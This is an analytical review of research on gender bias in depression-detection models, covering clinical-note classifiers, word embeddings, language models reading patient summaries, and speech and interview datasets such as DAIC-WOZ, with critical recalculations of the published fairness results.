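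Gender can improve a screening model's estimates when the model works from vague evidence, but the worked example suggests that the gain is tiny, about two fewer errors in 2,000 people. I would therefore expect the developer to justify using it. Gender should be an input only if the difference in prevalence was estimated from interviews rather than diagnoses, and if a test on new data shows that predictions improve for both women and men.

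## Classifiers that read clinical notes

A classifier that detects depression in hospital notes should give the same output whether a note says "she" or "he", because the annotation rule does not depend on gender. Researchers can therefore swap the gender words in a note and count any change in the output as an error. This test is easier to interpret than a comparison of error rates for real women and men, which can differ just because prevalence does.

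A group at Utrecht University ran the most direct tests of this kind for depression. In its papers from 2022 and 2023, classifiers built on medical text tended to give men more positive predictions, and classifiers built on general text tended to give women more. Depression is more common in women, so the group concluded that some models' bias does not reflect prevalence. But most of the differences were tiny, and the group had balanced its training notes, so the classifiers had no difference in prevalence to learn.

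### A language model trained on hospital notes

The Utrecht work follows an earlier study of MIMIC-III, *Hurtful Words* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2020). The researchers took SciBERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words in scientific papers, and trained it further on hospital notes. They then gave it sentences with the gender left blank, such as one about a 45-year-old with a history of schizophrenia. They scored each male or female word by dividing its probability in the blank by its baseline probability and taking the logarithm. A positive score means that mentioning the illness makes the word more likely.

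For mental illness, female words scored higher than male words before the extra training (−0.16 against −0.41), but male words scored higher afterwards (0.08 against −0.26). The retrained model also scored male words higher in six of the seven other topics, which included diabetes and HIV.

Zhang and colleagues explain the shift by the male majority in the notes. That can't be the whole explanation for mental illness, because women made up 51.6 per cent of the patients whose notes mentioned it. Men made up about 56 per cent of the records in the group's prediction tasks, so notes mentioned mental illness roughly 1.4 times as often in women as in men. A model that had picked up this pattern would have leaned towards women. The topic covers several disorders, though, so the result isn't specific to depression. (The 2023 Utrecht paper cites it the wrong way round, as a clinical model that leans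 towards women.)

The researchers also used the retrained model in 57 prediction tasks, none of which involved depression. The true positive rate differed significantly between women and men in 13 tasks, and in eight of these it was higher for men. About three differences would be expected by chance. To remove gender information from the embeddings, they trained a second network to predict gender from them and penalised the language model whenever the predictions were correct. The number of tasks with a gap in true positive rates fell from 13 to 9, but the number with a gap in false positive rates stayed at 20. A new classifier could still recover gender from the resulting embeddings.

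### Measuring the lean of an embedding

*Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* (Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues, 2022) found gender associations for mental disorders in two medical embeddings, and some of these associations conflicted with the medical literature. *The effects of gender bias in word embeddings on depression prediction* (Sogancioglu and Kaya, 2022) then compared four embeddings, two from general text and two from medical text, on depression alone.

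To measure an embedding's lean, they took ten pairs of words such as "her" and "him", subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair, and found the main direction that the differences share. They then calculated the cosine of the angle between this gender direction, g, and each word, w, on a list of N depression terms. A cosine of zero means that the word has no gender component. The formula they print is

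direct bias = (1/N) × Σ |cos(w, g)|.

The score uses the absolute value of each cosine, so it can't show which gender the words are closer to. Two words with cosines of 0.1 and −0.1 would score 0.1, although the cosines average to zero. The researchers still report a direction for each embedding, presumably from the signed cosines, but they do not describe how they got it.

The scores are also small. If the depression words pointed in random directions, the average absolute cosine would be about √(2/(πd)) in an embedding with d dimensions. The table compares that value with the reported scores.

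| Embedding | Source of text | Dimensions | Direct bias | Random directions | Reported lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W2VecNews | Google News | 300 | 0.04 | 0.05 | women |
| W-BERT | Wikipedia and books | 768 | 0.02 | 0.03 | women |
| BioWordVec | PubMed, a database of medical papers | 200 | 0.09 | 0.06 | men |
| Clinical-BERT | MIMIC-III notes | 768 | 0.04 | 0.03 | men |

The two general embeddings score no higher than random directions would, and the two medical ones score somewhat higher. This is only a rough comparison, because real embeddings do not spread evenly in all directions, but it suggests that the general embeddings' lean towards women is weak evidence by itself and that the classifiers' behaviour matters more.

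### Four versions of the training notes

The Utrecht classifiers were support vector machines, a standard type, and worked from each note's averaged embeddings. For each embedding, the researchers trained a classifier on each of four versions of the balanced training notes described earlier:

- the original text;
- a swapped text, with male and female words exchanged;
- a neutralised text, in which "he" and "she" became "patient" and "his" and "her" became "its";
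- an augmented set, containing both the original and the swapped notes.

The 2023 paper used 211 test notes, of which 51 were positive. The researchers made a gender-swapped copy of every note, so each positive note appeared once as a woman's and once as a man's. The two groups therefore had the same illnesses and differed only in the gender words. The researchers then divided the lower rate by the higher.

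The table shows the depression results from Sogancioglu and colleagues' 2023 study. Each cell gives the true positive, false positive and mismatch ratios. The letter shows whether the female (F) or male (M) versions received more positive predictions.

| Embedding | Original | Swapped | Neutralised | Augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W2VecNews | 0.90 / 0.91 / 4% F | 0.87 / 0.94 / 5% F | 0.70 / 0.51 / 25% F | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0% |
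| W-BERT | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0% | 0.94 / 0.97 / 2% F | 0.97 / 0.92 / 2% F | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0% |
| BioWordVec | 0.97 / 1.00 / 1% M | 0.97 / 0.96 / 2% M | 0.92 / 0.83 / 3% M | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0% |
| Clinical-BERT | 0.97 / 1.00 / 1% M | 1.00 / 0.96 / 1% F | 0.89 / 0.83 / 7% M | 0.97 / 1.00 / 1% M |

The neutralised column is the researchers' main evidence that embeddings pass on their bias to classifiers. The neutralised training notes contain no gender words, so a classifier can't learn from its labels that "she" or "he" signals depression. All four classifiers were still biased in the direction reported for their embedding. The researchers report consistent results with two other types of classifier.

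According to the paper's text, true and false positive rates were lower for the gender that the embedding favoured, but in its table they are higher. The table is almost certainly right, because the 2022 paper reports fewer missed cases for the favoured gender, which means a higher true positive rate.

Training on the augmented notes nearly eliminated the mismatches. Every note appears in both forms with the same label, so gender words do not help predict depression in the training data. The correction did not clearly reduce accuracy. F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.65 to 0.69 for W2VecNews, from 0.69 to 0.72 for BioWordVec and from 0.67 to 0.70 for Clinical-BERT, and fell from 0.69 to 0.66 for W-BERT.

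### How much 51 positive notes can show

With so few positive notes, a ratio can depend on a single patient. The true positive ratio of 0.97 for BioWordVec means that the classifier correctly flagged exactly one more male version than female version, for example 34 instead of 33. The same is true of Clinical-BERT. Its mismatch ratio of 1 per cent means that two or three of the 211 notes got different answers for their male and female versions. These differences are too small to show that a classifier built on clinical embeddings favours men.

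The results also differed between papers. Sogancioglu and Kaya used a larger test set of 312 notes and found 10 to 30 mismatches per classifier, or 3 to 10 per cent. With the original training notes, their Clinical-BERT classifier missed fewer depressed patients in the female versions, whereas the Clinical-BERT classifier in the 2023 paper found one more in the male versions. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, also favoured the female versions with Clinical-BERT, but favoured the male versions with W-BERT. Both results were the reverse of the bias reported for those embeddings.

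The neutralised results are more stable. In the 2022 paper, the support vector machines all leaned the same way as their embeddings, and so did the random forests, apart from one tie. But the two papers took their notes from the same source, so they do not independently confirm each other. If each of the four embeddings had an even chance of leaning either way, all four would match their reported direction one time in 16. That is suggestive, but a better test would use a dozen or more embeddings and repeat the split into training and test notes many times.

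The only large difference in the depression results is for W2VecNews with neutralised training, where the classifier's answer changed for about 53 of the 211 notes. Its training notes contained neither "she" nor "he", so these words first appeared in the test. A hospital that neutralised its training notes would also neutralise new ones, so this failure would not occur in practice. The result still shows the risk of neutralising only the training data.

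Averaging makes these classifiers sensitive to gender words. In a note of 1,000 words, a single mention of "depression" makes up a thousandth of the average, while 25 uses of "she" and "her" make up a fortieth. The evidence that should decide the label therefore has little weight, and changing only the pronouns can move a borderline note across the threshold. In one example from the 2023 paper, a depressed patient's note had a predicted probability of depression of 0.51 with female pronouns and 0.48 with male ones, which was enough to change the label.

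### Does the lean follow prevalence?

The depression experiment used balanced training notes, so it tests whether embeddings add gender bias, not whether a classifier trained on ordinary notes would reflect gender differences in prevalence.

The group's results for alcohol abuse are a better test of that. The training set had 10 positive notes from women and 50 from men, with 50 negative notes from each, so about 17 per cent of the women's notes were positive, compared with half of the men's. With the original training notes, all four classifiers leaned towards men, with mismatch ratios of 7 to 14 per cent. When the researchers swapped the gender words in the training notes, all four leaned towards women. The same reversal happened for substance abuse, where the training notes were equally unbalanced. A classifier trained on labels with a large gender gap learns that gap whichever embedding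 it uses.

For depression, swapping the words did not reverse the lean of the W2VecNews and BioWordVec classifiers. This is what one would expect if the lean came from the embeddings. But medical embeddings do not push every psychiatric label towards men. For psychiatric disorders other than depression, where the training notes were balanced, the BioWordVec and Clinical-BERT classifiers both gave positive predictions more often to the female versions.

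Sogancioglu and colleagues suggest that medical embeddings may associate depression with men because male pronouns and symptoms occur together more often in medical text. This may be because most of the patients are men, though none of these studies tested that explanation. In the MIMIC-III notes of the group's 2024 study, women had the higher rate of positive labels, but 53 per cent of the positive notes were men's because men had 58 per cent of all the notes. An embedding that reflected raw counts would therefore associate depression with men, while one that adjusted for men's larger share of the notes would associate it with women.

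This explanation has two weaknesses. BioWordVec was trained on medical papers, so the mix of patients in one hospital can't explain its lean. And in *Hurtful Words*, the lean towards men appeared for mental illness even though women were a slight majority of those patients. Researchers could test the explanation by counting the pronouns near symptom words in the embeddings' training text, or by retraining an embedding on notes and their swapped copies and checking whether the lean disappears.

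In the 2024 study, Sogancioglu and colleagues trained a BioWordVec classifier on notes with roughly their natural proportions of depression, and its false positive rate was significantly higher for women. Women's higher rate of positive labels would predict this direction, but it is the opposite of the embedding's lean towards men in the 2023 results. The measures differ, since this one compares real women's notes with real men's instead of swapped pairs. Even so, the 2023 results are not good grounds for assuming that a classifier using BioWordVec will favour men once it is trained on ordinary notes.

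### What clinicians wanted

In the same study, the researchers asked clinicians which kind of fairness mattered. Five of the eight participants judged the depression classifier. All five were women, and four worked in the Netherlands and one in Turkey. The researchers told them to assume the model would only raise an alert and would not directly influence the diagnosis.

The clinicians rated four measures: equal true positive rates (equal opportunity), equal false positive rates, equal F1 scores, and the same answer after a gender swap. All five said that a model should or must satisfy every measure, so the ratings did not distinguish the measures. The researchers then showed them pairs of imaginary models, each of which did better on one measure, and asked which was fairer. The clinicians favored equal opportunity most often, followed by equal F1 scores and equal false positive rates. The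 swap test came last, although two of the five had said a model must satisfy it.

The order depended on the purpose of the model. Six clinicians also judged a model that predicts violence by psychiatric patients, where a positive prediction could lead to medication or restrictions. They ranked equal false positive rates first, and none considered the swap test important. For depression, they may have preferred equal true positive rates because missing somebody who needs help seems worse than an unnecessary alert.

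Five people are too few to establish what clinicians in general think. Several participants found the fairness definitions hard to follow, counterfactual token fairness in particular, and the researchers had to explain them during the interviews. But all eight objected to making a model less accurate merely to equalise its performance, and wanted developers to improve results for the group that was doing worse instead.

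### Five corrections

The researchers tested five ways to make the depression classifier fairer. They divided the notes into ten parts, trained on most of them, tested on one part at a time, and repeated the procedure five times.

Augmentation and neutralisation worked as described above, except that the researchers also neutralised the test notes. They also trained separate models for women and men. A fourth method, reject option classification, is meant to balance the error rates by changing the model's low-confidence decisions.

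The fifth, reweighing, gives each training note a weight according to its gender and label. In the usual version, the weight is

P(gender) × P(label) / P(gender and label).

Of the 715 notes, 303 are women's and 412 are men's, and 253 are positive for depression. These counts give weights of 0.90 for a depressed woman's note and 1.09 for a depressed man's. Notes without depression get 1.06 for women and 0.96 for men. After weighting, 35 per cent of each gender's notes count as positive, so the weighted labels have no gender gap.

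All columns in the table except F1 and the mismatch ratio are ratios between the genders, with 1 as the ideal. An asterisk marks a significant change from the uncorrected model.

| Correction | Mismatch ratio | True positive ratio | False positive ratio | F1 ratio | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Separate models | 0.35* | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.67* |
| Augmentation | 0.00* | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
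| Neutralisation | 0.00* | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Reweighing | 0.02* | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Reject option | 0.03* | 0.81 | 0.73* | 0.89 | 0.67* |

Separate models and reject option classification significantly lowered F1, which the clinicians had said they would not accept. With separate models, swapping the gender words in a note also sends it to a different classifier, and 35 per cent of the answers changed. These changes may have little to do with gender, since each model learned from only part of an already small dataset. Two models trained on random halves of the notes might disagree nearly as often, but the researchers did not test this.

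No correction significantly improved equal opportunity, the measure the clinicians had put first. However, the uncorrected model may already have detected depression equally well in women and men. Each test part contained only about 12 positive notes from women and 13 from men. Even if a classifier had a true detection rate of 65 per cent for both genders, the observed rates would differ by chance in most parts, and dividing the lower rate by the higher in each part would give about 0.8 on average. If the researchers calculated the ratio this way, 0.79 is about what an equally sensitive classifier would produce. Their test found no significant difference between women's and men's true positive rates.

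Chance would also lower the false positive ratio, so 0.64 probably exaggerates that gap. The higher rate in women was significant, but the test treated 50 overlapping runs as independent, which makes differences look more certain than they are. Augmentation and neutralisation removed every mismatch but raised the ratio only to 0.66 and 0.69. Women's extra false positives must therefore come mostly from something other than the gender words, such as what doctors write about women who have no depression label.

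Sogancioglu and colleagues recommend augmentation or neutralisation for depression, which is sensible for a phenotype classifier because both methods fix a clear fault with almost no loss of accuracy. But the clinicians ranked that fault last, and a developer who reported only a mismatch ratio of zero would give the impression that the model was fair in every other way.

Both methods also rely on a fixed list of words. The English list leaves out nouns such as "husband", and it pairs "her" with both "his" and "him", so a program that turns women's notes into men's has to choose between them. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a test of medical advice from language models, instead used a language model to make the swaps, with instructions to change nouns such as "mother" and "husband" and leave the medical content alone. This handles more kinds of gender clue, but someone has to check that the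 editing model did not alter anything else.

### Language models as readers

A large language model can classify a note without training on labelled examples. It also takes account of word order, so it can preserve the meaning of a phrase such as "history of depression", which could be lost by averaging word representations. However, it has learned associations between gender and illness from its training text, and these may bias its answer when the evidence in the note is vague.

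In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B-Instruct, an openly available model, on 1,000 summaries of women's hospital stays that mentioned anxiety but not depression. They first replaced the gender words with neutral ones. They then copied the model's internal activity for the word "Male" or "Female" from a short sentence and inserted it while the model processed each summary, which assigned a gender without changing the neutral text. They asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression.

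Averaged over four wordings of the question, OLMo answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often for women. When the prompt stated the gender explicitly, the difference was 3.6 points. Ahsan and colleagues treat this as a bias, but the question was about risk, which gender can help predict. In the previous section's worked example, a perfectly calibrated model flagged 3.2 per cent of people only if they were female, so a difference of this size does not show that OLMo exaggerates the effect of gender. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to know which patients were depressed.

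A larger experiment, *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026), found an effect in the opposite direction. It tested ten versions of models from five families, including ChatGPT, Claude and Llama, on 1,152 invented case descriptions. Each description began with the patient's gender, ethnicity, age and social background. Half clearly described anorexia, and the models almost always diagnosed it. The other half were ambiguous, describing weight loss, social withdrawal and flat mood.

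In the ambiguous cases, the models diagnosed major depression in 37.4 per cent of women and 49.1 per cent of men. They also diagnosed anorexia less often in women (17.5 against 29.8 per cent), so women more often received some other diagnosis. If the models had followed population prevalence, they should have diagnosed both conditions more often in women.

None of the 720 answers about white women was major depression, while about half of those about white men were. One word in the introduction is unlikely to have made ten different models agree so completely. McCalla and colleagues report that the clinical text was identical within each matched pair, but an error in assembling the cases could produce this pattern. They have published the cases, so someone could check for such an error. Until someone does, the result is weak evidence that language models under-diagnose depression in women.

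Models can also assign a gender to a patient when none is given. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning by Large Language Models* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) removed the patient's sex from 50 case descriptions and made four models choose between male and female. All four chose female every time for the psychiatric cases. This fits a stereotype of mental illness as female, but the 50 cases covered 44 specialties, so only a few can have been psychiatric. When the researchers allowed the models to abstain, OpenAI's model always did, and the others did in 58 to 84 per cent of answers.

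In another part of the study, the researchers stated the patient's sex and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. The lists for the male and female versions contained different diagnoses in 58 to 78 per cent of comparisons. Some of the difference must be random, because the lists differed more when the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Comparing two sets of answers for the same sex would have shown how much was random, and every swap test on a language model should include that comparison.

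Gender seems to matter less when a case description makes the depression clear. The review *Leveraging chatbots for enhanced decision-making* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT's treatment advice for depressed patients did not depend on gender. Another review, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, found that 15 of 16 studies had detected gender bias in language models. These studies covered tasks as different as writing recommendation letters and interpreting images, so the total doesn't indicate which way a depression classifier would be biased.

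A test that swaps the patient's gender and checks only the depression label can miss harm from changes in other diagnoses. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) gave three recent models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, identical neurological symptoms for women and men. For young women, the models tended to choose raised pressure in the skull without a known cause, a condition that is more common in this group, and to rate the case as less urgent. The largest effects were comparable to a difference between 5 and 95 per cent. The condition can cause permanent blindness, so the women needed urgent care too. A model might similarly attribute a woman's fatigue or weight loss to depression and overlook a physical illness, but this experiment did not test that.

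Hospitals and care services may use a language model to shorten notes before a person or classifier reads them. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* compared summaries of care records that differed only in gender. Summaries by Google's Gemma model mentioned mental and physical health more often for men and used vaguer language for women, while those by Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference. The commentary *Sex and gender in digital mental health* adds that the study used 617 real records, and that in one case Gemma described a woman's cognitive decline and fracture risk as emotional sensitivity and anxiety. A depression classifier that read Gemma's summaries could therefore miss a woman's recorded symptoms or mistake a physical problem for a mood disorder, even if it ignored gender.

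None of these experiments compares a language model's answers on gender-swapped notes with a trusted depression label. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* comes closer to the right design, though it studied heart disease. It swapped the gender in 50 real hospital notes, ran GPT-4o repeatedly on both versions, and scored the model's answers against the patients' discharge diagnoses. Researchers could do the same for depression with the MIMIC-III annotations if they separated notes that state a diagnosis from those that only list an antidepressant. A model might take a citalopram prescription with no stated reason as evidence of depression in a woman but of something else in a man.

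## Detection from speech, interviews and social media

A tester can swap "she" and "he" in a hospital note without changing the medical content, but there is no equivalent swap for a voice. Women's voices are usually higher than men's, and detectors rely partly on pitch because depressed people tend to speak in a flat, monotonous way. Shifting the pitch of a man's recording to make him sound like a woman would also alter the sounds that the detector uses to detect depression.

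In writing, the same phrase can also point towards depression in one gender and away from it in the other. Sherman, Harrigian and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Gender in Deploying Social Media-Based Mental Health*, trained one model on men's Reddit posts and another on women's. The phrase "my mum" pointed towards depression in men's posts and away from it in women's, while "my son" did the opposite. "My husband" pointed away from depression in men and was neutral in women. Changing "my husband" to "my wife" would therefore alter what a post implies about the writer's life as well as their gender.

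Studies of speech, interviews and social media posts have to compare real women with real men, so any gap they find can come from the model, a difference in prevalence, the labels or who took part. The samples are often too small to separate these causes.

### The DAIC-WOZ interviews

Much of this research uses one dataset, the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz (DAIC-WOZ). It contains recordings of 189 people who each talked for 7 to 35 minutes with Ellie, an animated on-screen interviewer that a researcher controlled from another room. The participants filled in the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts, and a score of 10 or more counts as depression.

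The creators divided the interviews into a training set, a validation set for tuning models and a test set. The gender gap differs greatly between the three sets.

| Interviews | Women depressed | Men depressed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 17 of 44 (39%) | 14 of 63 (22%) | 1.74 |
| Validation | 7 of 19 (37%) | 5 of 16 (31%) | 1.18 |
| Test | 7 of 24 (29%) | 7 of 23 (30%) | 0.96 |
| All | 31 of 87 (36%) | 26 of 102 (25%) | 1.40 |

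A model can learn from the training interviews that women are more often depressed, which can lower its accuracy on the test interviews.

These totals are higher than those given earlier from Junias and colleagues, who counted 23 of 85 women and 19 of 101 men as depressed. Their counts of depressed people almost match those in the training and validation interviews alone (24 women and 19 men), although the 85 women and 101 men include all participants. They therefore seem to have counted the 14 depressed people in the test set as not depressed. The ratio between the genders stays at about 1.4, but a quarter of the depressed participants would have the wrong label.

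### Balancing the recordings

Bailey and Plumbley (2020), in *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, noted that earlier researchers had reported results on DAIC-WOZ without mentioning the gender gap. They rebuilt DepAudioNet, a neural network that was among the best audio-only detectors of its time. Its input is a mel-spectrogram, which shows how loud a recording is in each of 40 frequency bands from moment to moment. They trained it once on the usual data and once on a balanced set with 14 recordings each from depressed women, non-depressed women, depressed men and non-depressed men.

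With balanced data, the average F1 for depressed and non-depressed people fell from 0.627 to 0.539 with one training setting and from 0.634 to 0.549 with another. Bailey and Plumbley concluded that the network had used gender to predict depression, and that published results on the unbalanced data overstated how well such models detect depression.

The 0.09 drop is large, but it is doubtful that the model's use of gender explains it. The drop was measured on the 35 validation interviews, where 37 per cent of women and 31 per cent of men were depressed, so gender hardly helps to predict depression. Flagging every woman and no man would give an average F1 of 0.51 there, compared with about 0.49 for tossing a coin, so using gender could hardly have added 0.09. Losing training recordings doesn't explain much either, because DepAudioNet's standard procedure already cuts the non-depressed recordings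 to match the 31 depressed ones, and balancing gender only reduced the total from about 62 to 56. With 35 people, a few different predictions could produce a drop of this size.

With the first setting, F1 for detecting depression before balancing was 0.62 in women and 0.28 in men. Bailey and Plumbley also built a network that reads the sound wave directly, reasoning that a mel-spectrogram emphasises pitch and so reveals gender. In all four versions of that network, balancing raised F1 for depressed men and lowered it for depressed women. In one version, F1 rose from 0.27 to 0.60 for men and fell from 0.62 to 0.46 for women. The overall average changed by less than 5 per cent in either direction.

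### Subtracting the effect of gender

A method from December 2025 tries to remove the influence of gender without discarding recordings. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*, the researchers train two networks together. One sees only the person's gender. The other sees the gender and a numerical summary of the voice. If g is the output of the gender-only network and f the output of the network that also uses the voice, the combined prediction is log σ(g + f), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers then ask what the model would predict if it knew the gender but had heard nothing. They replace f with a learned constant, c, and subtract:

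corrected score = log σ(g + f) − log σ(g + c).

The remainder is meant to be the voice's contribution. But the network that produces f also receives gender as an input, and could infer it from the voice anyway, so the subtraction removes only part of gender's influence. The researchers don't report results for the simplest alternative, which is to leave out the gender input.

They trained on the 142 training and validation interviews and tested on the other 47, with two designs. One cuts each recording into short clips of equal length, and the other into answers to Ellie's questions. The uncorrected clip-based model had an F1 of 0.582 for men and 0.644 for women, and a disparate impact of 2.635. The published scores imply these counts:

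| Model | Depressed women found | Depressed men found | Other women flagged | Other men flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip-based, uncorrected | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 6 of 17 | 2 of 16 |
| Clip-based, corrected | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 of 17 | 4 of 16 |
| Answer-based, uncorrected | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 4 of 17 | 1 of 16 |
| Answer-based, corrected | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 2 of 17 | 3 of 16 |

The correction raised the clip-based model's F1 for men to 0.654 but lowered it slightly for women, to 0.631, although the researchers say that it improved detection for both genders. The model detected two more depressed men and two fewer depressed women than before, so its total stayed at 7 of 14. The answer-based model detected one more depressed person overall. Each model classified one more of the 47 people correctly.

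The disparate impact of 2.635 is the share of women flagged as depressed (11 of 24) divided by the share of men flagged (4 of 23). A perfect detector would score 0.96 on the test interviews, because depression was about equally common in both genders there. On the 142 training interviews it would score 1.58, because 38 per cent of the women and 24 per cent of the men were depressed.

A ratio of 2.635 is too high by either standard, but the earlier calculation for DAIC-WOZ showed that a weak detector can reach such a ratio without exaggerating the difference in prevalence. The same calculation with the training and test rates given here produces a ratio of 2.3. The model's main problem was that the gap in the training data didn't exist in the test data. The sample is also so small that a difference in flags this large would appear by chance about 6 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test).

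The training ratio of 1.58 happens to equal the one Brody and Hughes found in the US population with the PHQ-9, so the test set is the unusual part of DAIC-WOZ. A correction that removes the effect of gender should do well on that test set, whether or not it would in a clinic where more women than men are depressed. After the correction, both models flagged men more often than women (ratios of 0.72 and 0.75), which would be an error in the opposite direction in a population like that of the US.

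### Language models on interview transcripts

Transcripts omit the voice but keep the wording and topics. Junias and colleagues used them in September 2025 to compare two kinds of model. They fine-tuned Mental-RoBERTa, a 110-million-parameter model already pre-trained on text about mental health, on the interviews. For GPT-4o-mini, a much larger language model from OpenAI, they included only one, three or five labelled interviews in the prompt before each new interview to be classified.

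They also tried to make each model fairer. For Mental-RoBERTa, they balanced the data and changed the training objective. One version of the objective minimised the error for the group on which the model did worst, and another added a penalty for differences between groups. For GPT-4o-mini, they added to the prompt a list of typical signs of depression and an instruction to treat people equally regardless of gender, race and other characteristics.

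The table gives GPT-4o-mini's results with one example interview. The false positive rates were calculated from the published balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive rate and specificity.

| Model | True positive rate, men / women | False positive rate, men / women | Published fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental-RoBERTa, uncorrected | 39% / 53% | 5% / 8% | 0.86 |
| Mental-RoBERTa, worst-group objective | 73% / 82% | 32% / 35% | 0.92 |
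| Mental-RoBERTa, penalty for differences | 77% / 81% | 65% / 63% | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini, plain prompt | 74% / 81% | 36% / 23% | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o-mini, signs and fairness instruction | 78% / 81% | 38% / 27% | 0.97 |

Uncorrected Mental-RoBERTa has higher true and false positive rates for women than for men, as expected of a model that has learned that depression is more common in women. The corrected versions flag far more people of both genders, partly because half of the people in the balanced data were depressed.

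Junias and colleagues call their fairness score "equalized odds", but they compute it as 1 minus the difference in true positive rates. This leaves out false positives, so a model that flagged everyone as depressed would get a perfect 1. Of the three Mental-RoBERTa models, the one with a penalty for differences scores best, yet it flags almost two thirds of the people who are not depressed. The plain GPT-4o-mini prompt also scores well, although it wrongly flags men much more often than women.

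These false alarms in men are the opposite of the usual pattern. They could occur because men under-report their symptoms on the questionnaire, or because the model mistakes the way men talk for a sign of depression. Interviewing these men again, this time with a clinician, would show which explanation is correct.

The gap in GPT-4o-mini's true positive rates is less certain. The researchers describe it as significant for the plain prompt, but their table gives P = .07. With three examples in the prompt instead of one, the rates were 73 per cent for men and 71 per cent for women. The researchers attribute an improvement from 0.93 to 0.97 to the fairness instruction, but adding examples produced changes of about the same size.

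Three older chatbots gave less consistent results. In *Underneath the Numbers*, Spitale, Cheong and Gunes (2024) tested ChatGPT (with GPT-3.5), Meta's LLaMA 2 and Google's Bard between October and December 2023, so their findings are dated. They gave the chatbots transcripts from DAIC-WOZ and its extended version, E-DAIC, and asked for a PHQ-8 score. They report that results were often better for men, but accuracy was higher for women in nine of the 18 combinations of chatbot, dataset and prompt, higher for men in eight and equal in one.

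The ratio of flagged women to flagged men varied even more. With the basic prompt, ChatGPT's ratio was 1.15 on DAIC-WOZ and 16.28 on E-DAIC, probably because it flagged almost no men on E-DAIC.

Spitale and colleagues also told the chatbots the participant's gender. On DAIC-WOZ, ChatGPT's ratio rose from 1.15 to 1.38 when the prompt stated the gender, and fell to 0.67 when the prompt mentioned it only in the scoring instructions. If knowing the gender had a stable effect, both prompts should have moved the ratio in the same direction. A cleaner test would give the chatbot the same transcript twice, once with each gender stated. This is as close to a gender swap as transcripts allow, though a mention of a husband or a pregnancy might contradict the stated gender.

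### The United States and China

Cameron, Cheong and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Gender Fairness in Depression Prediction*, asked whether gender gaps differ between countries. They used E-DAIC, with 275 Americans, and the Chinese Multimodal Depression Corpus (CMDC), with 78 people who answered 12 set, clinician-approved questions. Both datasets label depression with a PHQ questionnaire. They trained seven simple classifiers on voice, word and facial features, separately and in every combination.

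The best overall classifier was 93 per cent accurate on the Chinese voice recordings and 69 per cent accurate on the American ones. On the Chinese recordings, it gave women positive predictions 0.69 times as often as men, and the ratios for the other six classifiers ranged from 0.44 to 0.75. The best classifier's ratio was 0.92 when it used voice, words and face together. On the American data, its ratio was 1.00 for voice alone and 1.03 for all three.

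Cameron and colleagues leave open whether the countries differ because depression presents differently or because the interviews were so different. They also don't report how many women and men in each dataset were depressed. Without those numbers, a ratio of 0.69 could reflect either a fault or a sample in which more men were depressed.

The American ratios have a further problem, because the F1 score of 0.80 probably measures how well the classifier recognises people who are not depressed. If it measured the detection of depressed people, an accuracy of 0.69 would require 62 per cent of the participants to be depressed and correctly flagged. Only 52 per cent would be depressed even if everybody added to DAIC-WOZ to make E-DAIC were.

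If the ratio also uses "not depressed" as the positive prediction, it will be close to 1 almost automatically. For example, a model that flags 20 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men as depressed has a ratio of 2 for the people it flags, but 0.89 for the people it clears (80 per cent of women and 90 per cent of men). The American results are therefore weak evidence that the classifiers treat women and men alike.

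Combining several sources of information does not reliably narrow gender gaps in newer models either. *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (2026) tested how well language models that accept speech recognise emotions in several languages. Adding other input to the speech often improved recognition, but it narrowed the gender gap in some models and widened it in others, and the effect could also differ between languages within the same model. These results apply only indirectly to depression.

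### Patients in treatment and on video calls

Most of these datasets rely on questionnaires and volunteers, but *Context Matters* (Bilalpur, Hinduja and colleagues, 2026) used patients who already had a diagnosis. Clinicians at the University of Pittsburgh interviewed them up to four times over 21 weeks of treatment and rated them on the Hamilton scale, counting a score of 15 or more as depressed. The data consist of 135 video recordings of 18 men and 32 women. The model had to detect who was still depressed, so differences in who seeks help or gets diagnosed could affect which patients were included but not how they were labelled.

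The researchers compared two approaches. In one, they gave measurements of facial muscle movements and head motion to a standard classifier. In the other, a network pre-trained on 9 million face images produced its own description of the face. To assess fairness, they calculated the ratio between the two sexes' true positive rates and the ratio between their false positive rates, and reported the smaller ratio.

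| Input | Balanced accuracy | Fairness ratio by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained network | 0.583 | 0.741 |
| Facial muscles | 0.621 | 0.979 |
| Head and face motion | 0.625 | 0.796 |
| Facial muscles and motion | 0.634 | 0.802 |

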